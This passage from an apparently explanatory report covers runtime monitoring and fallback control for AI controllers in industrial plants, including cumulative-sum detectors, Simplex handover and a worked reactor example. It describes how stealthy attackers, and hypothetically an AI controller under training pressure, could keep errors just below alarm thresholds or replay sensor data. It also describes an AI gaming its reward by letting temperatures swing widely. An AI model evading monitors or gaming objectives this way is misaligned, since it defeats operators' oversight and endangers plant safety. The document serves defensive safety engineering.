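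For the reactor, the monitor should therefore calculate two residuals so that an engineer can tell a bad command from broken equipment. The first uses the coolant flow that the AI ordered, and the second uses the flow that a healthy controller would have ordered. If the AI shuts the valve, only the second residual grows, but if the pump fails while the AI's order is correct, both grow.

The monitor can also use the same model to check the AI's latest command before it has affected the temperature, by projecting the temperature forward. With the coolant shut, a five-minute projection reaches 100 °C, so the monitor can raise the alert at once. The projection's accuracy depends on the model's, and errors grow the further ahead the monitor projects.

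### The cumulative-sum test

Residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for an error that persists. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The test subtracts a bias b at every sample. Engineers set b above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero.

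Suppose the reactor's monitor takes a sample every 15 seconds, with b = 0.5 °C and a threshold of 3. It uses a one-step prediction, meaning that it starts from the latest reading and predicts only the next one. Under healthy control at a steady temperature, it predicts no change. When the coolant stops, the vessel warms by 4 °C a minute, or 1 °C per sample. Each residual is 1 °C, and S grows by 0.5 each time:

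0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5

S first exceeds 3 at the seventh sample, after 105 seconds. The vessel is then at 87 °C, with a little over eight minutes left before harm. A single noisy reading would not have caused an alarm. If one reading is 1 °C too high and the next is normal, S rises to 1.0 and returns to zero two samples later.

If the cooling fails only partly and the vessel warms by 0.5 °C per sample, the residual equals the bias and S stays at zero. The temperature still rises by 2 °C a minute and reaches 120 °C in 20 minutes. The reactor therefore also needs a fixed trip on the temperature itself. A trip at 100 °C, for example, would act after ten minutes, leaving another ten before the vessel reached 120 °C.

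A smaller bias would narrow this blind spot. With b = 0.25 °C, the test would detect the partial failure after 195 seconds. But if ordinary noise makes the residuals average 0.3 °C, S would rise slowly in normal operation and cause a false alarm about every 15 minutes.

The monitor could also stop restarting the prediction at each reading. In the opening example, it compared 88 °C with a prediction that stayed at 80 °C throughout. With a fixed prediction, the partial failure produces residuals of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 °C and so on, and the cumulative test raises an alarm after 75 seconds. But errors in the model accumulate too. If the true steady temperature drifts harmlessly upward by 0.1 °C per sample, perhaps because an operator has changed the recipe, the same test raises a false alarm after 195 seconds. A practical monitor might use the one-step prediction for sudden failures and a slower test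 for gradual ones.

The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists a version that keeps separate totals for positive and negative residuals. This version suits the reactor because engineers can set a lower threshold for unexpected warming than for unexpected cooling.

### Tests with and without memory

A memoryless test checks each residual separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1.5 °C, the test would miss even a complete loss of cooling in the reactor, because no single residual exceeds 1 °C.

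Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that the vast majority of earlier detectors used memoryless tests. They compared memoryless and cumulative tests on a room-sized water-treatment plant in Singapore, on more than 200 gigabytes of traffic from a working US water utility, and in a simulation of power-grid frequency. The cumulative test did better in all three.

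In one trial at the Singapore plant, an acid-dosing pump kept running after its controller sent a stop command, but reported that it had stopped. The researchers had set both tests to the same false-alarm probability, and only the cumulative test detected the fault.

Urbina and colleagues then assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always keeps the test's result just below the threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker would always be zero, so they instead measured how far the attacker could push the process in a given time, and plotted this against the average time between false alarms. A good detector keeps the attacker from pushing the process far and rarely raises false alarms.

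One target was a water tank whose inlet closes when the sensor reads 0.8 metres. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker has to hide a 0.3-metre error to cause a spill. The team ran 20 undetected attacks, each lasting about 40 minutes. With the memoryless test, the tank overflowed unless the team set the limit so low that false alarms were very frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a setting that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

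A memoryless test lets an attacker add an undetected error as large as the limit at every step, whereas the cumulative test lets the attacker use up the threshold once and then add only b per step. In the reactor, that rate is 0.5 °C every 15 seconds, exactly the error in the partial failure that the test missed above.

Measuring the time between false alarms also shows that a low percentage can be misleading. The reactor's monitor takes 5,760 samples a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about six false alarms daily. One false alarm every 170 minutes would mean about eight a day. Operators could probably tolerate that if they only had to look at a tank each time, but no plant would accept eight automatic shutdowns a day.

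A malfunctioning AI usually has no reason to stay just below the threshold, so these are worst-case results for AI faults. The quality of the monitor's model matters for both attacks and faults. At the water plant's acid-dosing stage, the attacker needed more than five minutes to push the water to a damaging acidity when the monitor used the team's most detailed nonlinear model, and less than three minutes when it used simpler ones.

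In the power-grid simulation, a controller with an integral term, which responds to accumulated error, eventually corrected the deviation caused by a hidden attack on the actuators, while a purely proportional controller left it in place. Most industrial PID loops have an integral term, but a learned controller that replaces one has nothing equivalent unless its designers build it in or training happens to produce it. Keeping an ordinary PID loop beneath the AI therefore improves safety even when the monitor detects nothing.

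Two more recent papers found weaknesses in the cumulative-sum test. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) says that an optimised version of the test gives the quickest possible detection, but found it less accurate than the paper's own new detector. The test may also perform worse when the noise doesn't follow a normal distribution. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that the test often fails when an attacker precisely cancels the visible effect of an attack. A rival method, which looks for changes in the pattern of a sensor's readings over time, consistently did better. Neither paper supports a return to the memoryless test. The cumulative-sum test still seems a sensible default for AI faults that nobody is trying to hide, mainly because it is simple enough to verify.

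### A second controller on the same inputs

A second controller can reveal bad commands that a physical model alone would miss. The monitor gives it the same readings that the working controller receives and compares the two controllers' commands.

Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018), in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a monitor called SCADMAN that combines both methods. It merges the programs of all the plant's PLCs into one large program and links this to a physical model. In every control cycle, SCADMAN takes these steps:

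1. It checks whether the sensor readings lie within the range that the model predicted from the previous cycle.
2. If they do, it runs the merged program on those readings and works out which commands the PLCs should have sent.
3. It compares these with the commands that the PLCs report having sent, and raises an alarm if they differ.
4. If they match, it uses them to predict the next set of readings.

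Small errors can cause false alarms near a switching point. For example, a pump may be set to start when a tank reaches 800 mm, and the tank may be at 801 mm while the model puts it at 799 mm. When a decision depends on a sensor, SCADMAN therefore runs the program separately with the reading, the reading plus a margin, and the reading minus that margin. It accepts any command that one of these runs produces.

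The team tested SCADMAN on data from the same Singapore plant, known as Secure Water Treatment (SWaT). It detected all 36 attacks in the dataset, which other people had designed. Without the error margins, its false-positive rate was 0.36 percent. If that rate applies to each of the 496,800 data points from seven days of operation, SCADMAN produced about 1,800 false positives, or one every five or six minutes on average. With the margins and a 5 mm tolerance on tank levels, it produced no false positives.

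These are very good results, but they come from one plant, and SCADMAN's method has gaps. It starts each prediction from the last verified reading, so an attacker can shift the process gradually by keeping each change within the margins. Adepu and colleagues rely on the safety limits in the PLC programs to stop this before it becomes dangerous. SCADMAN also needs at least one uncompromised PLC whose readings are physically linked to those of the compromised one, so a plant with a single PLC has no such cross-check. SCADMAN receives its data from the PLCs over the plant's network, and the researchers assume that this channel is secure.

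*MARS* uses a second controller more narrowly, to work out which program changed a variable and whether it had permission. The second controller is a virtual copy of the PLC that runs beside the real one, and the monitor uses it to make these checks. Abbas and Xu report that MARS detected all 15 attacks they designed and raised no false alerts across 59,810 legitimate updates. The typical delay was about 30 milliseconds. When the malicious code ran only on the real PLC, MARS detected the violation in all 150 repeat runs and identified the responsible program in 140. These are the developers' own tests, on three laboratory systems. Abbas and Xu also assume that the main control program is trustworthy. A monitor for an AI controller can't make that assumption.

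A copy of a controller can be hard to keep in step with the original. *DNAttest* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) checks PLCs against a digital twin, a running simulation of the controller, and has to allow for uncertainty about the PLC's internal state. If the twin starts a ten-second timer one second after the PLC does, the two will briefly issue different commands even though nothing is wrong.

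The larger problem with an AI controller is choosing what to copy. A second copy of the same neural network will reveal tampering or a hardware fault in the original, but not mistakes learned in training, because both copies will make them.

A simple conventional controller would not repeat those mistakes, but its outputs would differ from the AI's even when the AI is right, because operators install AI to run the process differently. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved the valves in ways that surprised experienced operators and worked well. A monitor that required the AI's outputs to match the old method would have raised alarms throughout.

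One solution is to compare the predicted consequences of the commands instead of the commands themselves. For the reactor, the conventional controller might set the coolant valve at 50 percent while the AI chooses 46 percent. The monitor can infer little from that difference alone. If the physical model predicts that both choices will keep the vessel below 85 °C for the next five minutes, the monitor should do nothing. If it predicts that the AI's choice will lead to 100 °C and the conventional controller's won't, the monitor should raise the alert.

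### Detectors learned from past data

Where nobody can write a good physical model, engineers can train a detector on records of normal operation. A simple version learns the average of each measurement and how the measurements vary together. It then calculates how far a new set of measurements x lies from the usual pattern:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ contains the averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly the measurements vary together. The result, d, is the Mahalanobis distance.

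This distance can detect an unusual combination of individually normal values. In the reactor, more feed normally comes with more coolant. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4, which is unremarkable. If the feed is two standard deviations above average and the coolant two below, d² is 80. Each value is as far from its own average as before, but the combination almost never occurs in normal operation.

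A learned detector can therefore find faults that nobody thought to list, but it treats anything new as suspicious, including harmless changes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem can be in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. They scored the residuals of five published detectors on the SWaT data using half the squared Mahalanobis distance, and set the alarm level so that only 1 percent of the normal training readings exceeded it. On normal readings from the later test period, four of the five detectors raised false alarms 78 to 80 percent of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation, did so 1.3 percent of the time.

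Shi and colleagues did not test SCADMAN, but their result affects how to interpret SCADMAN's clean false-positive record, which comes from seven days of data. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering PLC logic from data, reports that the SWaT plant ran normally for seven days and then under attack for four. The plant's normal behaviour apparently looked quite different to most detectors in the later period, so a week without false alarms is weak evidence about the following month. GeCo's result supports SCADMAN's basic approach of modelling the process, but a rate of 1.3 percent is far too high for a detector that trips equipment directly.

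Retraining sometimes works. Shi and colleagues paired the five detectors with three industrial datasets and tried updating each detector's picture of normal operation from recent data. They measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.751 when they never updated and 0.759 when they always did. It was 0.809 when they updated only if normal-looking scores had stayed high for most of the recording, but they could make that choice only after seeing the whole recording, which a live monitor can't do.

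Some updates made detection worse. On the SWaT data, for example, updating reduced GeCo's AUC from 0.887 to 0.518. If the recent data include a long attack, the detector can learn to treat it as normal. The same could happen with a slowly failing AI controller. If the reactor's monitor relearned normal operation every night, a temperature that rose by 1 °C a day would never look unusual. The fixed temperature trip should therefore never update itself.

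In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) sorted the attacks in the same three standard test datasets by their visible effects, such as drift, spikes and oscillation, and found that the datasets differed widely. The SWaT attacks typically produce frozen readings, whereas one of the other datasets consists mainly of repeating patterns. A detector that does well on SWaT may therefore do badly on a plant where the typical fault is a slow drift.

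Kampourakis and colleagues also tested a standard classifier on the SWaT data. On a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored 85 out of 100 when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 38 when it also had to name the type of behaviour. The researchers point out that the type affects the response, since a slammed valve may require an immediate trip, whereas a slowly drifting sensor may need recalibrating over several hours.

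*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), which studies the effect of abnormal data in training records, notes that the ranking of detectors can shift substantially with the choice of metric and test procedure. Before giving any learned detector a role in safety, a plant should test it on the plant's own records, from a period not used to train or tune it.

The AI controller and a learned detector often train on the same historical data. If the reactor has never run with a particular grade of feed, both will be unreliable when that grade is first used. A physical model doesn't depend on that history in the same way, although it may also need correct data about the new feed.

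### Readings the controller cannot alter

All of these methods fail if their readings are false. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant. As Giraldo and colleagues describe it, the attackers took over a PLC and changed its commands to the frequency converters that set the rotors' speed. The rotors repeatedly ran far too fast and then far too slowly, while the PLC reported normal operation to the control room. On another type of controller, the attackers recorded 21 seconds of genuine sensor values and replayed them throughout the attack.

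A monitor that read those values from the control-room network would have found residuals close to zero. Similarly, if someone replayed 21 seconds of reactor readings around 80 °C, the cumulative total would stay near zero while the vessel's actual temperature passed 120 °C. Giraldo and colleagues argue that the control room could have detected Stuxnet by monitoring the frequency converters through an independent channel.

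A crude replay can be detected because real noise never repeats exactly. One measure used by Kampourakis and colleagues compares a signal with itself 5 to 30 samples earlier. At one reading a second, a signal replayed in a 21-second loop would match itself almost perfectly at 21 samples. But a careful attacker could add fresh noise, and many industrial processes repeat themselves, so this measure is useful only as an extra check.

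Even without an attacker, a network fault can leave the last good value in the monitor's memory, and a gateway that converts units wrongly can give the AI and the monitor the same wrong reading. The reactor's out-of-band temperature sensor avoids both problems.

Giraldo and colleagues worked out what a monitor can detect depending on which parts of a control loop an attacker controls. They assumed the monitor sits on the field network, which connects the controller with its sensors and actuators.

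| Parts under the attacker's control | Can the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| Controller | Yes, but it needs a second controller for comparison |
| Sensors | Yes, with a physical model |
| Actuators | Usually, with a physical model |
| Controller and actuators | Usually, with a physical model |
| Sensors and actuators | No |
| Controller and sensors | No |

"Usually" allows for rare attacks on actuators whose effects don't appear in the available sensor readings. The top row covers a faulty AI controller with working sensors and valves. The bottom row applies if the AI can also alter the readings the monitor receives. In that case even the best detection algorithm will not help, so giving the monitor separate readings matters more than giving it a better algorithm.

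### Field-bus taps, raw signals and electromagnetic emissions

A field-bus tap copies the messages that pass between a controller and its sensors and actuators. Unlike a monitor in the control room, it captures the commands the controller actually sends rather than the ones it reports. It can also catch brief events that a control-room monitor may miss, because messages on a field network can pass every 400 microseconds and control-room systems request data far less often. Giraldo and colleagues built a monitor of this kind in a water-treatment testbed and showed that it could detect attacks that control-room monitoring would have missed.

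However, a tap is only partly out of band, because the messages it copies still travel over a production network. In their earlier experiments, Urbina and colleagues used a malicious device in the field network to alter readings in transit. A tap between that device and the PLC would have copied the altered readings.

Duplicating the raw sensor signal avoids this problem. Many industrial sensors report a value as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If a temperature sensor covers 0 to 200 °C, the current is

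I = 4 + 16 × T / 200

At 80 °C the sensor passes 10.4 milliamps, and at 120 °C it passes 13.6. A device called a signal isolator can send a copy of this current to the monitor over a separate pair of wires. No software on the PLC or the network can change the copy. A current well below 4 milliamps indicates a broken wire, so the monitor can distinguish a lost signal from a low temperature. But wiring each signal separately adds cost, and some newer sensors have only a digital output. To check the AI's commands as well, the monitor needs a copy of the signal to the valve.

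Electromagnetic monitoring checks whether the controller is running the right program. A working processor gives off faint radio emissions that depend on what it is doing. Van Aubel, Papagiannopoulos and colleagues (2017), in *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems*, placed a small loop probe over the processor of a Siemens PLC and recorded its emissions with an oscilloscope. Their method first checks how long the program takes to run. If the time is as expected, it compares the emissions with a recorded profile. The team showed that the method could distinguish even small changes to a program.

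The technique works even if malware has corrupted the PLC's own reports, but it would be awkward to use for tripping equipment. The monitor needs a profile for every legitimate path through the program, including rare ones, such as an emergency action that the PLC takes once in ten years. Van Aubel and colleagues expected engineers to use the technique mainly for occasional spot checks, because fast oscilloscopes would probably be expensive. Monthly checks, for example, would be too infrequent to stop a reactor that overheats in ten minutes.

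Electromagnetic monitoring is poorly suited to a neural network. A typical network performs the same sequence of calculations whatever its inputs, and only the numbers change. Monitoring might reveal that someone had replaced the software, but a bad decision by the correct software would probably look much like a good one.

The three methods can't be compared on a common score. Van Aubel and colleagues tested changes to a PLC program, Giraldo and colleagues tested attacks on a water plant, and a duplicated signal is only an input to a test, so its usefulness depends on that test. SCADMAN and MARS have high detection rates, but both use data that the PLCs supply. A plant can't assume that it will get the same rates from out-of-band readings, or that the rates would hold if the PLCs supplied false data.

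A faulty sensor can defeat all three methods. A field-bus tap and a duplicated signal both copy the false reading, and electromagnetic monitoring would show the PLC running its program correctly on that reading. The monitor's own sensor should therefore preferably differ from the controller's in type and location. The temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor would be a further check, because it shows roughly how much heat the coolant is carrying away.

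### Why an AI controller diverges

An attack or a broken part can disturb any controller. Learned controllers can go wrong in additional ways, each of which needs a different check.

One cause of divergence is an input unlike the training data. A new supplier's feed, for example, might release 30 percent more heat than any in the training data. The network would still produce a coolant setting, and nothing in the setting would show that it was an extrapolation. The monitor can measure how far the current inputs lie from the training data, using a measure such as the Mahalanobis distance, and raise an alert before the temperature changes. But this works only if some input reflects the change. If the new feed has the same flow rate and temperature as the old one, the inputs look normal, and the first sign will be that the vessel warms faster than the model predicts.

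Drift is slower, as when deposits build up on the reactor's cooling surfaces and the same coolant flow removes less heat each month. If the AI fails to compensate for a loss of 10 percent, the vessel warms by 0.1 °C per sample, far below the cumulative test's bias of 0.5 °C. If the AI does compensate, the temperature stays at 80 °C and looks normal, but the valve stands further open each month and leaves less spare cooling for an emergency. The monitor should therefore track the valve position over weeks as well as the temperature over minutes.

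A bad model update usually causes a sudden change at a known time, which makes it easier to diagnose. With daily retraining, as at the Trane sites, such a change could come on any day. Before a new model takes control of the reactor, it should run alongside the old one on live readings without moving any valves. Engineers can then examine the cases where the two models' outputs differ most. The monitor should record which model version is running, and nobody should update the monitor on the same day as the model, because the updated monitor could miss a fault in the new model.

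The hardest cause to detect may be an objective that the AI meets in an unintended way. Suppose its training rewarded low coolant use and an average temperature close to 80 °C. The AI might learn to let the vessel swing between 55 °C and 105 °C, which gives the right average and perhaps saves coolant. Its score would stay high, so operators could not detect the problem by watching for a drop. A fixed temperature limit would catch the swings, as would comparison with a physical model of steady operation.

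If training penalises the AI for setting off the monitor, the AI might learn to avoid alarms by running the reactor properly, but it might instead learn to warm the reactor by slightly less than 0.5 °C per sample. It would then behave like the attacker whom Urbina and colleagues assumed, even though nobody intended it to. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's alarms and thresholds out of the AI's training, and by basing the final trip on a measurement that the AI neither receives nor is rewarded for.

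## Handing over to a simpler controller or shutting down

After an alert about the AI controller, the equipment can keep running under a simpler controller or trip to its safe state. Running on the simpler controller avoids the cost of a shutdown, but it makes sense only if that controller can recover the process from the state the AI left it in.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement for such a handover is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues introduced in the 1990s. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. It has three parts:

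- A high-performance controller runs the equipment nearly all the time, although nobody has proved it safe. In an AI-controlled plant, this is the learned model.
- A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, though it may be slower or use more energy.
- Decision logic checks the state of the equipment and selects which controller's commands reach the actuators.

The safety argument for this design doesn't depend on the AI, so engineers can verify the fallback controller and the decision logic once, then retrain the AI every night without repeating that work. The argument holds only if every AI command passes through the decision logic. A maintenance connection that let the AI write directly to the valve would invalidate it.

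In 2013, Mohan and colleagues extended the idea to industrial controllers that malware might have taken over, with the Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A). As Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu describe it in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a separate monitor checks each PLC's timing, memory use and communication patterns against a model of safe operation. If a PLC deviates from the model, a decision module can take control away from it. Lanotte and colleagues classify the S3A tests as simulation-based. The design is better suited to detecting tampering than bad decisions by a neural network, because a network that chooses the wrong coolant flow takes the same time and memory as one that chooses the right flow.

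### The recoverable set

The decision logic needs to know how far the AI can go before the fallback controller can no longer rescue the process. The states from which it still can make up the recoverable set:

R = {x : if the fallback controller takes over at state x, the equipment stays safe from then on}

In the reactor, the fallback could be a conventional PID loop that is able to open the coolant valve fully. Suppose full flow takes a minute to arrive, a delay that the earlier arithmetic left out. Let T be the temperature and q the rate at which the reaction would warm the vessel without cooling, normally 4 °C a minute. If no heat leaves during that first minute, the temperature rises by q degrees. Full flow then removes 8 °C a minute. The reactor is recoverable if

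T + q < 120 and q < 8

Starting at 100 °C with the normal q of 4, the vessel peaks at 104 °C and then cools. If unreacted material has built up and q is 9, the vessel reaches 109 °C after a minute and keeps warming by 1 °C a minute with the valve fully open. It reaches 120 °C eleven minutes later. A rule based only on temperature would treat both cases alike, although conventional control can save the vessel only in the first. A trip might still save it in the second, because it also shuts the feed, and the heat release then falls.

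For most equipment nobody can calculate the exact recoverable set, so engineers look for a simpler region inside it. A common choice is an ellipsoid,

xᵀPx < 1

where x lists the deviations from normal operation and the matrix P sets how much each one counts. Nesti and colleagues treat the left-hand side as an instability index, which is 0 in normal operation and 1 at the edge of the region. If the region is too small, the AI loses control earlier than it needs to. If it is too large, the fallback controller may take over a process that it can't save.

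### When control has to pass

It is tempting to let the AI run until the equipment leaves the recoverable set and then switch. By that time, though, the fallback controller can no longer guarantee a rescue. The decision logic has to look at least one step ahead. The next state depends on the present state x, the AI's command u, and disturbances w, such as a change in the coolant's temperature:

x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k), w(k))

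The logic passes the AI's command only if the next state lies in R for every disturbance within the assumed range. Otherwise it hands control to the fallback controller immediately.

If the equipment starts inside R, this rule keeps it recoverable at every step. When the logic passes a command, it has already checked that the next state will be in R. When it refuses one, the present state is still in R, and the fallback controller can by definition keep the equipment safe from there. This holds however the AI chose its command, but it depends on the model F, the limits on w, and a correct reading of x.

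With the coolant off and q at 4, the edge of the reactor's recoverable set is 116 °C. The temperature rises by 1 °C in each 15-second step, so the logic must open the valve once the vessel is above 115 °C. If the sensor might read 2 °C low and the handover takes another 15 seconds, the limit falls to 112 °C. A careful designer would switch much earlier, because a real reaction speeds up as it warms.

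### Switching back

The simplest return rule gives control back to the AI as soon as the equipment re-enters the region it left. If the AI is still faulty, the equipment leaves again at once. Suppose conventional control takes over the reactor at 90 °C and returns it at 89 °C, while the AI keeps ordering the coolant valve shut. Ignoring delays, the reactor warms by a degree in 15 seconds under the AI, then cools by a degree in 15 seconds with the valve fully open. The valve would open and close 120 times an hour, which would soon wear it out.

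Engineers therefore set the return threshold well inside the handover threshold, and the gap between them is called hysteresis. Nesti and colleagues hand control back only when the instability index has fallen to 0.1. In the reactor, returning at 81 °C instead of 89 °C would stretch each cycle from 30 seconds to four and a half minutes. This would reduce wear on the valve, but the cycling would continue indefinitely.

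A minimum time under the fallback controller also slows the cycle. Neither measure shows whether the AI has recovered, since one checks only the equipment and the other only the elapsed time. A temporary disturbance may justify returning control to the AI automatically, but after a second handover within an hour, the logic should keep the AI disconnected until somebody has found the cause.

### Experiments with fallback controllers

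In a study first released as a preprint in 2025, Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems on real equipment. Each system ran on a single chip with two isolated software environments. One environment held the neural network, and the other held the decision logic and the fallback controller. Only the second environment commanded the motors.

Their first machine was a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A small neural network, trained in simulation, controlled the motor, with a conventional linear controller as backup. In the illustrated run, someone pushed the pendulum and the network drove it towards instability. The logic switched to the linear controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then switched back to the network. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee would require the one-step prediction. They left it out because their estimated region was cautious and time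 was tight, and they report that the omission never caused a failure. The slowest of 10,000 network responses took 3.976 milliseconds, and the control period was 4 milliseconds.

Their other machine was a wheeled rover that followed a 20-metre corridor using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. As the rover neared an obstacle, the logic capped its speed at 1.5 metres a second, then at 1, and then stopped it until an operator acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the logic issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, and the rover weaved but completed the course without colliding or stopping.

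These runs show that the handover works on physical machines, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate. The safety logic and the neural network also shared a LiDAR and a chip. A faulty LiDAR could have given both wrong data, and Nesti and colleagues did not study sensor faults. Using a single chip saves space and power on a robot, but a chemical plant has room for a second computer and a second sensor.

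*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several fallback controllers work better than one, using a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. One fallback controller drove at 1 metre a second and could recover from more situations, while the other drove at 1.5 metres a second and returned to the path sooner. The switching logic could start a recovery with the slower controller and change to the faster one when the robot was closer to its path.

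The team first ran four sets of 1,000 simulations in which the robot behaved exactly as their equations predicted. In every run they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from its path, although the logic checked only one 0.05-second step ahead. With both fallback controllers available, the robot was on average 0.439 metres off its path when the logic intervened, compared with 0.406 metres for the slower controller alone and 0.392 metres for the faster one. Having both therefore let the main controller take the robot three to five centimetres further off its path before the logic intervened, a modest gain for the extra complexity.

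A more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, broke the one-step rule. The robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres, and the logic had to look ten steps ahead to keep it within one metre. The team then tested the physical robot on circular paths with different numbers of look-ahead steps:

| Steps ahead | Time ahead | Largest deviation on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 11.44 m |
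| 5 | 0.25 s | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

At ten steps, each fallback controller kept the robot within one metre when used alone, but the combination failed in 3 of its 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues trace the failures to moments when the logic switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Adding a second fallback controller created a new way to fail, which is a good reason to keep the fallback simple.

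At 15 steps there were no failures in 70 interventions across all configurations, though a true failure rate of about 4 percent could still produce that result by chance. Only the last test used a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In that test, with the logic looking 12 steps ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs on an urban course.

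The mathematics was correct in the ideal simulation, so the failures came from differences between the equations and the robot's actual behavior. A chemical plant would also differ from its equations, but engineers can't deliberately drive the process to its limits a few dozen times to measure the difference, so they need a larger margin.

### Correcting single commands

The decision logic can also change a bad command and leave the AI in charge. A safety filter looks for the permitted command closest to the one the AI chose. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures the remaining margin and limits how fast it may shrink. For the reactor, a simple version is

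T(k+1) − T(k) ≤ 0.05 × (100 − T(k))

At 80 °C, the filter allows the vessel to warm by up to 1 °C in 15 seconds, which is how fast it would warm with the coolant off. At 90 °C, the limit is 0.5 °C in the same time, so the filter has to open the valve far enough to remove half the heat. At 100 °C, the filter allows no warming.

A filter interferes less than a full handover, but it can leave a faulty AI in control indefinitely. If the AI keeps ordering the valve shut, the reactor reaches 90 °C after about three and a half minutes and then rises slowly towards 100 °C. It would stay just below a trip set at 100 °C, and every command would comply with the rule, even though the reactor had lost half its margin. A filter therefore needs a counter that triggers a handover if the corrections continue.

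Jäger and colleagues list other drawbacks. For complicated equipment, finding the closest permitted command can take too long, and sometimes no permitted command exists, as happened with the cooling agent at the Trane sites. Small fluctuations near the limit can turn the correction on and off rapidly. Blending the AI's command with the fallback controller's gives a smoother transition, but the two commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the blended command steers straight into the post.

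Runtime enforcement applies fixed rules to the sequence of commands. Lanotte and colleagues put a small device between each PLC and the equipment. The device passes commands that comply with the rules, suppresses those that don't, and inserts a required command if the PLC fails to send it. Insertion matters for the reactor, where the dangerous mistake may be failing to open the coolant valve.

The researchers tested the method with three PLC programs on Raspberry Pi computers and three enforcement devices on field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips with configurable circuits. The controllers and devices were real, but the water plant was simulated. The tests used five kinds of malware designed to overflow tanks or damage a valve and a pump.

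In one attack, the first PLC stopped sending commands to close a valve. The original rule for that PLC covered only the pumps, so a tank overflowed even though the device enforced the rule correctly. The researchers then added a rule that the valve must close in the same program cycle as any request to close it. With this rule, the device inserted the missing command and the tank did not overflow. The final rules countered all five attacks.

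Lanotte and colleagues prove that their devices let through only sequences that follow the rules. The proof doesn't establish that the rules are sufficient, as the overflow showed. It also holds only if the devices receive true readings, because the researchers excluded attacks on the sensors and the network that carries their signals.

### A graded response for the reactor

The reactor can use all three responses, starting with the least disruptive. The thresholds below are examples, and a real plant would derive them from its own hazard analysis.

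| Response | What happens | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the command | The AI stays in control, but the logic replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one | The AI orders a valve opening below 30 percent, or closes the valve by more than 5 percentage points in 15 seconds |
| Conventional control | The logic disconnects the AI, a PID loop holds 80 °C, and the feed follows a fixed recipe | The limits act four times in a row; the cumulative test raises an alarm that points to the AI's commands; the five-minute projection reaches 100 °C; or the AI sends nothing for 30 seconds |
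| Trip | Feed shut, coolant fully open, stirrer running | The vessel reaches 100 °C; it is still warming two minutes after a handover; the cumulative test points to broken equipment; or the independent temperature signal fails |

Suppose the AI orders the coolant valve shut when it is half open. The limits let it close by only 5 percentage points every 15 seconds, so it takes a minute to reach 30 percent. The vessel warms by about 1 °C in that time, compared with 4 °C if the valve had closed at once. By then the limits have acted four times in a row, and conventional control takes over at 81 °C. The projection might trigger the handover sooner if it uses the AI's original command.

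If the AI instead moves the valve slowly to 30 percent and holds it there, it breaks no limit. The vessel warms by 1.6 °C a minute, too slowly to trigger the cumulative test. After seven and a half minutes it is at 92 °C and the five-minute projection reaches 100 °C, so conventional control takes over and opens the valve. If full flow takes a minute to arrive, the vessel peaks below 94 °C and the plant avoids a trip.

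A broken coolant pump calls for a different response, because neither a PID loop nor the AI can cool the reactor without water. Both of the monitor's residuals grow in this case, so the logic skips conventional control and trips the reactor after 105 seconds, at 87 °C. Trying conventional control for two minutes first would let the vessel reach 95 °C. The trip still needs a source of water, such as the raised tank.

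The logic should also skip conventional control if the fault might affect the fallback controller. When an intruder may have altered readings on the production network, a PID loop that uses those readings is no safer than the AI. In Yokkaichi the fallback depends partly on operators, who can't take over in 15 seconds, so a fast process with a manual fallback should go straight to its safe state.

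Engineers usually make a waiting PID loop track the current valve position so that the valve doesn't jump when the loop takes over. But if the AI has just shut the valve, the loop would start with it shut and might take minutes to open it. The reactor's loop should start from a stored opening of at least 50 percent, even though this makes the valve jump.

The 100 °C trip belongs in the safety instrumented system and must work independently of the rest of the logic, so that a fault in the graded logic that delays a handover cannot also delay the trip.

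### Whether the decision logic may use AI

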